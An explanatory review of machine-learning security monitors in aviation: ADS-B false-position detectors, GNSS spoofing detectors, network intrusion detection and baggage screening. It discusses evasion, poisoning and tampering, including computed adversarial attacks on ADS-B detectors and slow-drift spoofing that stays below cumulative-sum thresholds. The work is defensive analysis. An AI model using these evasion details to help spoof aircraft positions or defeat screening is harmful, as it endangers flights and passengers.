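# Robustness of AI security monitors in aviation against evasion, poisoning and tampering

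## What AI security monitors do in aviation and how they can fail

An AI security monitor checks data, radio signals, computer networks or images for signs of attack, using machine learning for at least part of the judgement. Aviation uses or is testing four main kinds, which detect false aircraft positions, interference with satellite navigation, intrusions on ground and aircraft networks, and prohibited items in baggage. The detector is the model inside the monitor that turns an input into a score or a label. It relies on sensors to supply its input, software to carry its alarms, and people to act on them.

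Airports already use baggage-screening software, but the learned detectors for positions and navigation signals are mostly research prototypes, which their makers test on recorded traffic with simulated attacks. Most published error rates are therefore for tools that nobody relies on yet.

### Aircraft positions and navigation signals

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio using Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). These messages carry no authentication to prove that a real aircraft sent them, so an ADS-B anomaly detector has to use the reported movement to assess whether they are believable.

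Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, built a prototype monitor for ground-based air traffic management. It takes a sequence of reports from one flight, with position, altitude, ground speed, heading and vertical rate, and labels the sequence as genuine traffic, false altitude, false ground speed or false heading. The team first trained a model on genuine traffic to predict the next message, then made four copies and trained each on labelled examples to recognise one of the four classes. The copy that returns the highest probability determines the label. Many older designs are trained without labelled attacks. They learn to reconstruct normal traffic and raise an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the received message.

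Delay is a problem because the intended user is an air traffic controller. Ngamboé and colleagues compared two models, and the more accurate one took 7.26 seconds to produce a result. Secondary radar, which controllers use alongside ADS-B, refreshes every 5 to 12 seconds, so the researchers consider this delay acceptable in quiet airspace but limiting in crowded airspace. A faster model took 2.1 seconds but made more mistakes.

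Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, face two kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming overpowers the genuine signals with noise, while spoofing sends false signals that look genuine. Some monitors examine the radio signal directly. *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms* (2026) belongs to research on small learned models that sort interference into types. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) concerns monitoring with cheap commercial receivers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported the second project.

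Other monitors infer interference from its effect on aircraft. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (Park, Lee and Son, 2026) applies a statistical method to 607 million ADS-B reports from Northeast Asia. The method picks out reports that imply an implausible speed, compares each with neighbouring reports from the same aircraft to remove receiver clock errors, and groups the remaining anomalies into regional events. During five weeks in which an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon, 3,065 position anomalies passed the method's tests, although the study had no independent measurement of the interference. More than 99% of these anomalies arrived with the aircraft's own quality indicators at or above the US regulatory minimum, so a monitor that waited for those indicators to drop would have missed nearly all of them.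 A learned detector using the same feed would have the same problem with its inputs.

A working monitor of this type would warn air traffic control, which would warn crews. At present, crews often warn controllers instead. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin of non-mandatory advice from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists standard phrases for pilots and controllers among its main additions.

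The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, found in its September report *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the FAA had no defined capability to detect all spectrum-related threats in real time. This finding does not rule out partial monitoring. According to a later GAO blog post, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, tools for continuous monitoring exist, but FAA officials said the agency does not have them and cited budget constraints as a key reason. The FAA can therefore investigate only after someone reports an incident. The post also describes interference around Dallas in 2022, which GAO attributes to spoofing and which delayed more than 230 departures. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that the FAA had also not completed formal risk assessments for seven of the eight systems GAO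 reviewed. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, including one on continuous monitoring.

An accident in New Mexico in May 2026 illustrates how GPS interference is detected through pilots' reports. According to AVweb, the crew of an air ambulance told controllers they had lost GPS during US military jamming, crews of three other aircraft reported the same, and a controller then asked the military to stop. The air ambulance crashed, and all four people aboard died. Investigators have not determined a probable cause, so the accident does not prove that interference caused the crash or that a monitor would have prevented it.

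### Networks on the ground and in the aircraft

An intrusion detection system reads traffic on a computer network, or messages on an aircraft's internal data links, and sends an alert when something resembles a known attack or departs from normal behaviour. On the ground, security analysts at an airline, an airport or an air navigation service act on these alerts. *Safeguarding Skies* (Sivakorn, Rujiratanapat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed airport incidents from 2022 to 2024 and found denial-of-service attacks, ransomware and the exploitation of software flaws. It lists state-backed groups, criminals, political activists and insiders as likely attackers.

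The US aviation sector reported 290 incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency in 2020, 562 in 2022, 151 in 2024 and 352 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*. These figures are not counts of successful intrusions into flight systems, and GAO knows of no reported successful attack on an aircraft's avionics. In that audit, GAO also rated the FAA's plan to improve its own cyber monitoring, detection and response as only partially implemented.

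Monitoring inside the aircraft is much less mature. ARINC 429 is one of the main standards for data links between instruments in commercial aircraft. *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator* (2024) reports finding only one earlier study of its security, which examined whether intrusion detection was feasible. That study used data from circuit boards that produce valid messages but are not avionics equipment, so its dataset does not represent what real instruments send. A detector that learns normal behavior from such boards may misjudge a real aircraft even when there is no attack.

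There is also a gap between the two domains. In Help Net Security's *Aviation cyber risk sits on the ground*, Eliran Almong, chief executive of the aircraft-security firm Cyviation, says airline security teams cannot see satellite-navigation interference. Their tools collect logs from computers and networks, and interference leaves no trace in those logs, so the first sign is a pilot's written report. Almong has a reason to stress this gap because he sells products to address it, but GAO's account of the FAA is similar.

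### Baggage

Automated prohibited item detection systems (APIDS) scan X-ray or computed tomography (CT) images of bags for objects that passengers may not carry and mark them. According to Passenger Terminal Today, Fraport, the operator of Frankfurt Airport, announced regular use of APIDS in January 2026. According to Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, the software works with more than 50 CT scanners across all the airport's terminals, and security staff make the final decision about the items it flags.

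How much protection that final decision gives depends on which bags staff look at. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) allows either a screener or the software to examine each image from an explosive detection scanner, and requires a screener to resolve every alarm from the software. A bag that raises no alarm may therefore pass without anyone viewing its image. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that one product has been approved for this "alarm-only" way of working. The absence of an alarm then carries considerable detector authority, meaning what a detector's output may change by itself. It is unclear from Fraport's announcement whether Frankfurt staff view every image or only those with alarms.

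The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which runs common tests of security equipment, publishes a list of products that meet its standards. The 28 July list (ECAC, 2026) contains APIDS software from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. Each entry specifies the algorithm version, scanner and trays, but none gives a detection or false-alarm rate. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that the evaluation is neither approval nor certification, which remain with national authorities, although the trade press refers to certification.

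Maastricht Aachen Airport put a related system for hold baggage into use on 1 July 2026. Passenger Terminal Today reports that it handles more than 1,800 bags an hour and that the airport claims to be the first in the world to operate it. Smiths Detection supplied the system, as well as the Frankfurt scanners. The manufacturer can keep training an additional detection layer to recognise new materials and ways of hiding things. This could keep the system current, but it also means that the source of the new training data matters for security.

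### Where an attacker can intervene

In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the input to a monitor that is in use and working as designed. The attacker shapes a radio message, a navigation signal, the contents of a bag or a stream of network traffic so that the monitor fails to flag it.

Poisoning happens earlier, in the detector's training data. Both the ADS-B prototype and the Korean interference study used data from the OpenSky Network, whose receivers volunteers help run. Such a feed is cheap and covers a wide area, but because it is open, an attacker may be able to corrupt a model that trains on it. The effect may appear only months later, when the retrained detector receives the input the attacker planned for.

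Tampering is an attack on the monitor's software, model file or settings, on the inputs on their way to the detector, or on the channel that carries the alarm to a person. Evasion can also involve inputs. Packing a bag so that the scanner's image misleads the software is evasion, while altering the image file between the scanner and the software is tampering. Access controls and digital signatures can stop the altered file but not the deceptively packed bag, because the bag's image is authentic.

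Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's internal parameters and can calculate which change to an input will lower its score. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and must learn from the detector's responses or from a substitute model. An attack built against a substitute may also work on the real detector. This is called transfer, and it makes secrecy about the model a weaker defence than it first appears. So few baggage screening products are approved that two airports may run the same algorithm, in which case an attack would not have to transfer to a different model to work at both.

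To judge whether a laboratory attack threatens a real airport or air traffic service, it helps to separate what the attacker must know, control and be able to repeat. The knowledge includes the model, its training data, its threshold and what happens after an alarm. An insider may know much of this without any technical skill.

How much an attacker controls differs greatly between the four kinds of monitor. Ngamboé and colleagues assume an attacker with complete control of the ADS-B channel, who can suppress genuine messages so that the controller receives only false ones. They consider this plausible because suitable radios are cheap, though owning a transmitter is not enough to control everything that several scattered receivers pick up. A person with a bag chooses its contents but cannot control the scanner or its settings. A network intruder can alter traffic only in ways that still allow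 the intrusion to work.

Many laboratory attacks improve over thousands of attempts, using the detector's answer after each one. At a checkpoint, however, a failed attempt may end in a search and an arrest, and someone who sends false aircraft positions may never learn whether an alarm went off. These obstacles are smaller for an attacker who obtains a copy of the product and practises in private, so controlling who gets the monitor software is a protective measure.

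### The threshold and the cost of false alarms

Most detectors produce a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, in which an attack goes unflagged, but increases false alarms, in which the monitor flags normal activity. Raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors requires a better detector or better inputs.

Real attacks are rare, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, according to GAO. Suppose a monitor checks each flight once and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal flights, a rate invented for this example. It would produce about 44 false alarms a day, or 1,320 in a 30-day month. If there is one real attack that month, then even if the monitor catches it, only 1 in 1,321 alarms is real, or less than 0.08%.

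The general formula, for N normal flights, n attacks, a false-alarm rate f and a detection rate d, is:

share of alarms that are real = dn / (dn + fN)

Because n is so small, the result depends almost entirely on f. The table applies the same arithmetic to three threshold settings, using error rates that are all invented.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate per flight | False alarms a day | False alarms per real attack | Attacks missed |
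|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 440 | 13,200 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 44 | 1,320 | 10% |
| High | 0.01% | 4.4 | 132 | 30% |

If each alarm takes 20 minutes to examine, the middle setting requires nearly 15 hours of work a day, almost all of it on false alarms. An operator therefore has good reason to raise the threshold, and the decision will keep looking right because the operator sees the hours saved but not the additional attacks missed. However, a higher threshold lets an attacker falsify a position or signal by a larger amount without triggering an alarm.

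The prototypes are some way from even the middle row. Ngamboé and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.2% for their better model, on test data with equal numbers of samples in each class. If the model made one judgement per flight, 44,000 flights a day would produce 528 false alarms. But it judges sequences of 50 reports at ten-second intervals, or a little over eight minutes of flight. A two-hour flight contains about 14 of these sequences, so if every flight lasted two hours, there would be roughly 7,400 false alarms a day. This is a rough extrapolation from a laboratory rate, but it shows that false-alarm rates per flight and per judgement can differ by a factor of ten or more. The first thing to establish about any quoted rate is therefore whether it is per flight or per judgement.

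Operators can do better than raising the threshold by requiring several signs to agree before anyone receives an alert. Park and colleagues, for example, count an event only if at least two aircraft show anomalies close together in space and time. In the four weeks before the official GPS warning, their method reduced 4,836 suspicious reports to 65 confirmed anomalies and no events; while the warning was in force, it reduced 54,309 reports to 3,065 anomalies and 250 events. When they ran an older method on the same suspicious reports, it produced 56 events before the warning and 47 during it. However, the two-aircraft rule means that an attack on a single aircraft can never count as an event.

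A rise in alarms also does not prove that a monitor has improved. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026), which looks for interference in satellite observations, notes that more flags may only mean more false alarms. It therefore checks the satellite detector against scheduled interference at a US missile range and against moments when several aircraft at once reported degraded position quality. The aircraft reports are a sensible reference where interference lowers the quality indicators, but they would miss the anomalies around Incheon, where the indicators mostly stayed high.

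### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a detector judges correctly. Robustness, or robust accuracy, is the share that it still judges correctly when an attacker can make the most damaging change within their reach to each input. If f is the detector, x an input, y its correct label and Δ the set of changes available to the attacker, an input counts towards accuracy when f(x) = y, and towards robust accuracy only when f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ. As long as Δ includes making no change, robust accuracy can never be higher than accuracy, and it can be far lower.

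Under this definition, no detector has a single robustness figure. The attacker's control over the input determines the size of Δ, while their knowledge and the number of attempts they can make determine how close they come to the worst change in Δ. Robustness to a white-box attacker who can adjust every pixel of an X-ray image is therefore different from robustness to a traveller who can only rearrange a suitcase.

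Ordinary tests, even demanding ones, do not show how well a monitor performs against an attacker who adapts to it. Ngamboé and colleagues tested their model on a type of attack that was absent from its training, in which a moving aircraft appears to stand still. The miss rate rose from 1.0% to 5.6%, and the false-alarm rate from 1.2% to 3.6%. They reasonably take this as a sign that the model generalises, but they fixed the attack in advance and did not adjust it in response to the detector. The attacks in the main test also followed a fixed pattern, with each false value growing by the same step from message to message.

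A test of robustness would let the attacker alter the size and timing of those steps until the model returned "genuine", then check whether the remaining falsehood was still large enough to mislead a controller. If it was too small, the detector was effective even though it raised no alarm, because the attacker could evade it only by giving up the intended effect. The "attacks missed" column in the table, like the published miss rates, covers only attackers who do not take the threshold into account. The detector may miss every attack by someone who can find out where the threshold lies.

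## Evading detectors of false aircraft positions and navigation signals

An aircraft normally works out its position from satellite signals and broadcasts it over ADS-B. An attacker can mislead a controller by sending false ADS-B messages or by spoofing the aircraft's satellite receiver so that the aircraft itself reports the wrong position. Learned detectors for both attacks mostly look for records that depart from normal flight, so evading them requires a false record that resembles a normal one and still does damage.

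### How an ADS-B anomaly detector reaches a decision

*Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (Habler and Shabtai, 2017) describes one of the earliest learned detectors for ADS-B, and many later designs follow the same steps. The detector takes a window of 15 consecutive messages from one flight and extracts the speed, latitude, longitude, altitude and heading from each. It adds the distances to several fixed points around the departure and destination airports, which indicate how far along its route the aircraft is.

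A neural network then compresses the window into a short list of numbers and uses that list to approximate the original messages. The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM) model, which processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. Habler and Shabtai trained a separate model for each route, using only genuine flights. Each model rebuilds normal windows accurately but makes larger errors on windows unlike its training data.

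The next step turns those errors into a score. If xᵢ is the list of values from message i and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt version, the score of a window W is

A(W) = Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ))

The sum runs over the messages in the window, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions and falls as they diverge. Habler and Shabtai set the alarm threshold at the value that exceeded 95% of the scores of genuine windows, so about one genuine window in twenty raises an alarm.

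Habler and Shabtai tested the detector on six routes, with 54 to 80 flights each, by altering 70 consecutive messages in every test flight. When they added random noise or spliced in messages from another route, the detector raised the alarm at the first altered message. In a third attack, the reported altitude drifted a further 400 feet from the true value with each message. The detector then took 26 to 37 messages on average to raise the alarm, depending on the route and the direction of drift. By then the reported altitude was wrong by more than 10,000 feet, while airliners in cruise often pass only 1,000 feet above one another. The paper reports that the detector eventually caught every attack, but it flagged only 37% to 65% of the windows that contained drift. Habler and Shabtai attribute the delay to drift altering only one of the values in each message.

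They also tried raising an alert only after 15 suspicious windows in a row. This cut false alarms to between 0.05% and 1.28%, depending on the route, and still caught every attack. However, a drifting attack can run even longer before the alert.

This design can struggle when behaviour that is normal in one phase of flight is alarming in another. *DAE* (Chevrot, Vernotte and Legeard, 2021) uses one network to compress each window but three to rebuild it, one each for climb, cruise and descent. Each of the three has its own threshold, set three standard deviations above the mean score of its training windows. In simulated crashes, the new model flagged 93% of the windows. A version of Habler and Shabtai's model flagged 0.3%, because a crash resembles an ordinary descent.

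### What a successful false track has to satisfy

Evasion is a problem with several constraints that the attacker must meet at once. Let x be the true record of a flight, x′ the false record that reaches the detector, and τ the threshold. The attacker needs an x′ for which:

- A(W) ≤ τ for every window W that contains a false message;
- the distance between x′ and x is at least D, the error needed to mislead a controller;
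- x′ is physically plausible, with speeds, turns and climbs that the aircraft could perform and that agree with one another;
- the attacker can actually suppress, replace or add the messages concerned.

The most informative figure for a defender is the largest D at which all four conditions can still hold. Chevrot and colleagues mention 5 nautical miles, a little over 9 kilometres, as a separation that ADS-B could allow in airspace without radar. If the largest undetectable error in such airspace were 20 kilometres, a low miss rate on a standard set of attacks would offer little reassurance. The ADS-B studies report miss rates for attacks of a fixed size and do not search for the largest undetectable error.

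In one test, Chevrot and colleagues shifted an aircraft's reported position by one degree of latitude and one of longitude, about 132 kilometres, and kept the shift constant. Their detector flagged only 5% of the shifted windows, and the version of Habler and Shabtai's model they tested flagged 3%. The new model receives the distance between consecutive positions rather than latitude and longitude, and a constant shift changes that distance only when the shift begins or ends. The team left out the coordinates so that the model would work in regions where it had not trained, which it did, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on a test set that included American and Australian flights. A simpler statistical method caught 49% of the shifted windows but raised false alarms on 31% of the windows in that test set. A single radar return would expose a 132-kilometre error, but the learned model lacks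 the input it needs to detect one.

Physical plausibility checks can also help a careful attacker. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which deals with crowd sensors, reviews attacks on learned detectors in other physical systems. Some of these attacks search only among changes that keep the measurements consistent with each other, because detectors reject contradictory data. A plausibility rule therefore narrows the attacker's choices, but according to the review, nobody has measured by how much. For aircraft, *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) lists the rejection of physically impossible tracks among the proposed defences for collision-avoidance systems. It also notes that no global standard exists for validating ADS-B messages within the time that commercial avionics allow.

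Weather and congestion push genuine flights off their usual paths, so a detector has to tolerate some variation to avoid constant false alarms. Chevrot and colleagues conclude that an attack within this normal range will probably go undetected if the attacker follows the protocol and the flight plan.

### Training a detector on gradual attacks

Gradual changes are the hardest to detect because each false message differs only slightly from the one before, and a short series of them can look like an ordinary manoeuvre. A detector that predicts the next message bases each prediction on earlier messages. If those are already false, its predictions drift with them, which makes the change even harder to detect.

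Ngamboé and colleagues addressed this by training on labelled examples of gradual attacks and by using models with longer memories. They used an extended LSTM (xLSTM), which can store more information about earlier messages, and a transformer, which compares every message in the sequence with every other. The first stage of training used only genuine traffic from OpenSky, and the second used OpenSky data from a different day, with a mixture of genuine and falsified flights. The researchers held back 20% of the mixture for testing and tested the combined classifier on data from a third day.

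The researchers report an F1 score of 98.9% for the xLSTM and 94.3% for the transformer. F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision depends on how common attacks are, and about three quarters of the test samples were attacks. If only one sequence in 1,000 were false, the xLSTM's reported recall of 99.0% and false-alarm rate of 1.2% would give a precision of about 8% and an F1 of about 14%. The 98.9% is useful for comparing models on one dataset but does not describe how well the detector would work for a controller.

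A separate test, in which the models only had to tell genuine messages from false ones, gives some idea of what the labelled examples contributed. An autoencoder, which learns only from normal traffic, missed 9.9% of the attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. The xLSTM missed 1.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. The two models differ in design as well as in training, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in misses came from the labels. The researchers also compare their F1 scores for false ground speed, around 99%, with scores of 89% to 94% in earlier studies, but those studies used other data and attacks, so the comparison is loose.

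F1 fell to 91.0% for the xLSTM and 83.2% for the transformer on an attack absent from training, in which a moving aircraft appears to stand still. This is an odd choice for testing how well a detector copes with subtle new attacks, because an airliner cannot stop in mid-air. A one-line rule would catch every case, yet both learned models lost accuracy.

No attacker adapted to the detector in any of these tests. Each gradual attack also altered only one value, which made the false records less consistent than they could have been. In the altitude attack, for example, the reported altitude rose by an extra 82 feet every ten seconds, or nearly 500 feet a minute, but the attack did not change the reported vertical rate. The model may have learned to detect this contradiction rather than the drift. Checking this would require repeating the test with false records whose values agree with one another.

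### Attacks computed against the detector

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*, used knowledge of the detector's inner workings to attack it. The group had earlier fooled a classifier trained on labelled examples of spoofing. They describe the 2024 study as the first demonstration of adversarial attacks on unsupervised ADS-B detectors, which learn what is normal without labelled attacks.

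The attacks targeted four models. Two predict the next message, one with an LSTM and one with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative. The other two rebuild a window of messages, one with an LSTM encoder-decoder like Habler and Shabtai's and one with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which represents each window as a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. Another algorithm sets the threshold by drawing a boundary around the errors that normal data produce.

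In the main experiment, a white-box attacker changes every input value slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. The simplest version does this once, and a second version repeats it in smaller steps. Luo and colleagues' version also takes neighbouring messages and earlier steps into account, so that the changes suit a whole stretch of flight. They trained the detectors on 50 flights from the OpenSky Network and tested them on 40 others, after falsifying the second half of each record. The table shows the results of their attack, the strongest of the three, and of retraining the detectors afterwards.

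| Detector | False alarms, before and after attack | Misses, before and after attack | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.1% → 94.5% | 10.7% → 2.7% | 90.1% | 51.4% | 75.4% |
| GRU | 9.0% → 92.8% | 10.9% → 2.8% | 90.0% | 52.0% | 77.9% |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 7.9% → 91.0% | 8.6% → 3.6% | 91.8% | 52.7% | 78.2% |
| VAE | 4.9% → 91.1% | 7.7% → 2.4% | 93.7% | 51.6% | 77.3% |

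Accuracy fell to about half because half of the test data was normal and the detectors now flagged nearly all of it. The detectors also missed less of the false data. Luo and colleagues describe two possible goals for an attacker, making normal data look false and making false data look normal, but their results demonstrate only the first. They suggest that their changes made all the data more anomalous, which also made the false data easier to spot. To evade detection, an attacker would need to reduce the model's error while preserving the false track's effect, and the experiment does not show how difficult that is.

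The result still matters for security because users would soon ignore or switch off a monitor that flags nine out of ten normal records. An attacker could then send false positions without having to evade the monitor.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between models, by applying changes calculated for the LSTM to the other three. Accuracy fell by 36.9% for the GRU, 35.4% for the LSTM encoder-decoder and 28.5% for the VAE. The simplest attack transferred less well, reducing accuracy by 14% to 19%. The test favoured the attacker by permitting larger changes than the main experiment. It also helped the attacker that the models appear to have been trained on the same 50 flights, which probably made them more alike than detectors from separate suppliers would be.

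### What adversarial training recovered

The last column of the table shows the effect of adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attack examples. Luo and colleagues added 20 of the 40 attacked flights to the training data and tested on the remaining 20. Accuracy recovered to 75–78% against their own attack and 84–89% against the simplest one, but never returned to its original level.

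Even this partial recovery is hard to interpret, because the study gives only overall accuracy for the retrained models. This kind of detector learns what to treat as normal, so adding altered flights to its training data may stop the false alarms by widening the range of flights it treats as normal, which may also let more false tracks through. Without separate rates for misses and false alarms, we can't tell whether the defence made evasion easier.

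The test attacks also used the same settings as the attacks in the retraining data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can keep developing new examples, which adversarial training cannot deal with. They rejected three other defences, two because they need labelled data and one because it needs a model from which an attacker cannot calculate useful changes. They had not tested detectors based on transformers or on graph neural networks, which model relationships between data points. They also had not tried attacks that repeatedly query the detector. They recommend that designers consider such attacks from the start.

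No independent replication on ADS-B detectors seems to have been published. In industry, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* reports that calculated changes also defeat current detectors for plant measurements. For road traffic, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) aims to design a stronger detector that withstands attackers who adapt to it. In adversarial reinforcement learning, an attacker and a defender typically improve by trial and error against each other, so the defender trains against more than one fixed set of attacks. It is unclear whether this approach would suit aircraft tracks, because road networks and flight paths restrict attackers in quite different ways.

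### From recorded data to the radio channel

Luo and colleagues altered recorded data without transmitting any signals. They assume an attacker can change ADS-B data through the radio channel or compromised equipment. They argue that the attack is fast enough for live use because it produced 100 altered samples in 5.63 seconds.

Another difficulty, besides speed, is that the study's method calculates the change to each message partly from the next six messages, which at ten-second intervals extend up to a minute into the future. An attacker who invents an entire track knows those messages in advance, but one who alters a real aircraft's reports would have to predict them. Each OpenSky record also summarizes many radio messages, so to change a record precisely, an attacker would have to control the underlying messages at every contributing receiver. Very small changes may also disappear when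 the transmitter rounds the values. The effect of rounding is hard to judge because the study states its limit on the changes as a number with no equivalent in feet or miles.

Habler and Shabtai point out that a receiver can also expose an attacker on the ground by comparing a signal's strength with the claimed position, although a transmitter on a drone would be harder to catch this way. An insider who can alter data between the receiver and the detector avoids these obstacles. That would be tampering rather than evasion, and the results from recorded data would apply to it almost directly.

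*Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a detector with two parts, one that classifies messages and one that classifies aircraft. Its developers built a radio spoofer and tested the detector with real transmissions under controlled conditions, in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs reflections. The experiment shows that researchers can safely test over the air. A similar test with messages tailored to the detector would help to settle whether attacks like those of Luo and colleagues work when transmitted by radio as well as in a data file.

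### Detecting false satellite-navigation signals

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) reports that GPS spoofing of aircraft is increasing. This raises a different problem from false ADS-B messages, because the aircraft broadcasting the wrong position is real and its transmitter is genuine, so checking who sent the message would not reveal the error.

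Some detectors measure signal strength. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) measures how the signal-to-noise ratio changes as the antenna turns. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, so turning the antenna affects their strengths differently, whereas signals from a single spoofer come from one direction and tend to change together. To evade this check, an attacker must reproduce the way the strengths of genuine signals change, as well as the signals' content.

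*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) applies signal strength to the identity and position messages that small drones broadcast. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeatedly predicts a measurement and then corrects itself, estimates what the receiver should observe. The difference between prediction and observation is called the innovation. For a single measurement, the test statistic is

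ν² / S

where ν is the innovation and S is its expected variance. A large value means that the signal does not fit the claimed position. The division by S makes the test fair when conditions are noisy, but it also means that an attacker can hide a larger error in a noisier environment.

Other detectors examine how measurements change over time. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) trains deep learning models on sequences of measurements, including some with missing signals. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that detectors based on individual signal or vehicle features miss important information about gradual attacks. Its method uses the difference between satellite-derived and actual motion and how that difference changes, since a small discrepancy that keeps growing is more suspicious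 than one that comes and goes.

A third approach compares satellite-derived positions with the vehicle's behaviour. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes systems for cars that predict the next location from on-board sensors, or compare measured acceleration with the acceleration implied by those positions. An attacker can respond by moving the false position so slowly that the discrepancy stays within the sensors' normal error. Detectors built to find sudden jumps are of little use against such slow drift. One example is the method in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring*, which identifies abrupt inconsistencies in reported positions.

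### Slow drift and the cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum test addresses slow drift by adding up small discrepancies instead of judging each one alone. Let rₜ be the extra distance, in one direction, by which the reported position moves away from the expected path at update t. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

The allowance k offsets ordinary measurement error, and the test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level h. A second total can track deviations in the opposite direction.

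Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spoofer shifts the reported position by a further 12 metres at every update. A single-step test with a threshold of 50 metres does not detect this. A running total that subtracts an allowance of 5 metres from each shift grows by 7 metres per update. With an alarm level of 100 metres, the alarm sounds at the fifteenth update, when the total reaches 105 metres and the reported position is 180 metres from the true one. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of drift and ignores measurement noise.

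| Drift per update | Single-step test | Cumulative-sum test | Position error when the cumulative-sum test fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Fires at update 1 | Fires at update 2 | 120 m |
| 20 m | Never fires | Fires at update 7 | 140 m |
| 12 m | Never fires | Fires at update 15 | 180 m |
| 6 m | Never fires | Fires at update 101 | 606 m |
| 4 m | Never fires | Never fires | No alarm, and the error keeps growing |

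A slower drift therefore produces a larger error before the alarm sounds, and a drift at or below the allowance never triggers it. At one update per second, a drift of 4 metres per update adds up to 14.4 kilometres in an hour.

The test does limit what any attacker can achieve, even one who knows both settings. If the total has not exceeded h after n updates, the accumulated error is at most h + kn. With these numbers, the limit is 175 metres after 15 updates and 18.1 kilometres after an hour at one update per second. The defender therefore knows the worst case in metres and can decide how soon another source must confirm the position. Learned detectors rarely come with a comparable guarantee. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* found only one certified guarantee for a detector of this general kind, and it concerned the alignment of sequences in time rather than a physical law.

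The limit holds only if the attacker cannot influence the expected path. The path could, for example, be based on speed from inertial sensors, which measure motion without outside signals. If the system instead predicts each position from earlier satellite positions, a steady drift soon becomes part of the prediction and the discrepancies shrink towards zero. A smaller allowance would tighten the limit, but ordinary errors would accumulate and cause false alarms. Inertial sensors drift too, so the allowance cannot be zero.

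### Detecting drift from a drone's behaviour

In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) used simulated drones to test a different way of accumulating evidence. A program trained by reinforcement learning controlled each drone, which had to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. Part of this program, the critic, estimates how much future reward a proposed action will bring. On a normal flight, this estimate settles towards zero as the drone approaches its goal. During the spoofing attack, it stayed low because the drone was acting on a false position.

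The detector watches the critic's estimates for the moment at which their pattern changes. It considers every possible length of time l since the last change and updates the probability of each when a new estimate qₜ arrives:

- no change, so the run grows to l + 1: P(l) × (1 − H) × p(qₜ | l)
- a change, so the run restarts at 0: the sum over all l of P(l) × H × p(qₜ | l)

Here H is the assumed chance of a change at any update, and p(qₜ | l) is the probability of the new estimate if the current run has lasted l updates. The detector scales the results to add up to 1, then raises an alarm if the most probable run is very short.

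In the simulated attack, the drone's apparent position moved smoothly towards a false location over 50 time steps. Panda and Guo assumed an attacker close to the drone who could match the timing, strength and direction of genuine signals, which would be hard to do against an airliner in flight. They report near-perfect accuracy for their detector over 20 test episodes. The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative-sum test, often missed the attack, and an LSTM autoencoder raised more false alarms. The study shows these results in a chart without exact figures.

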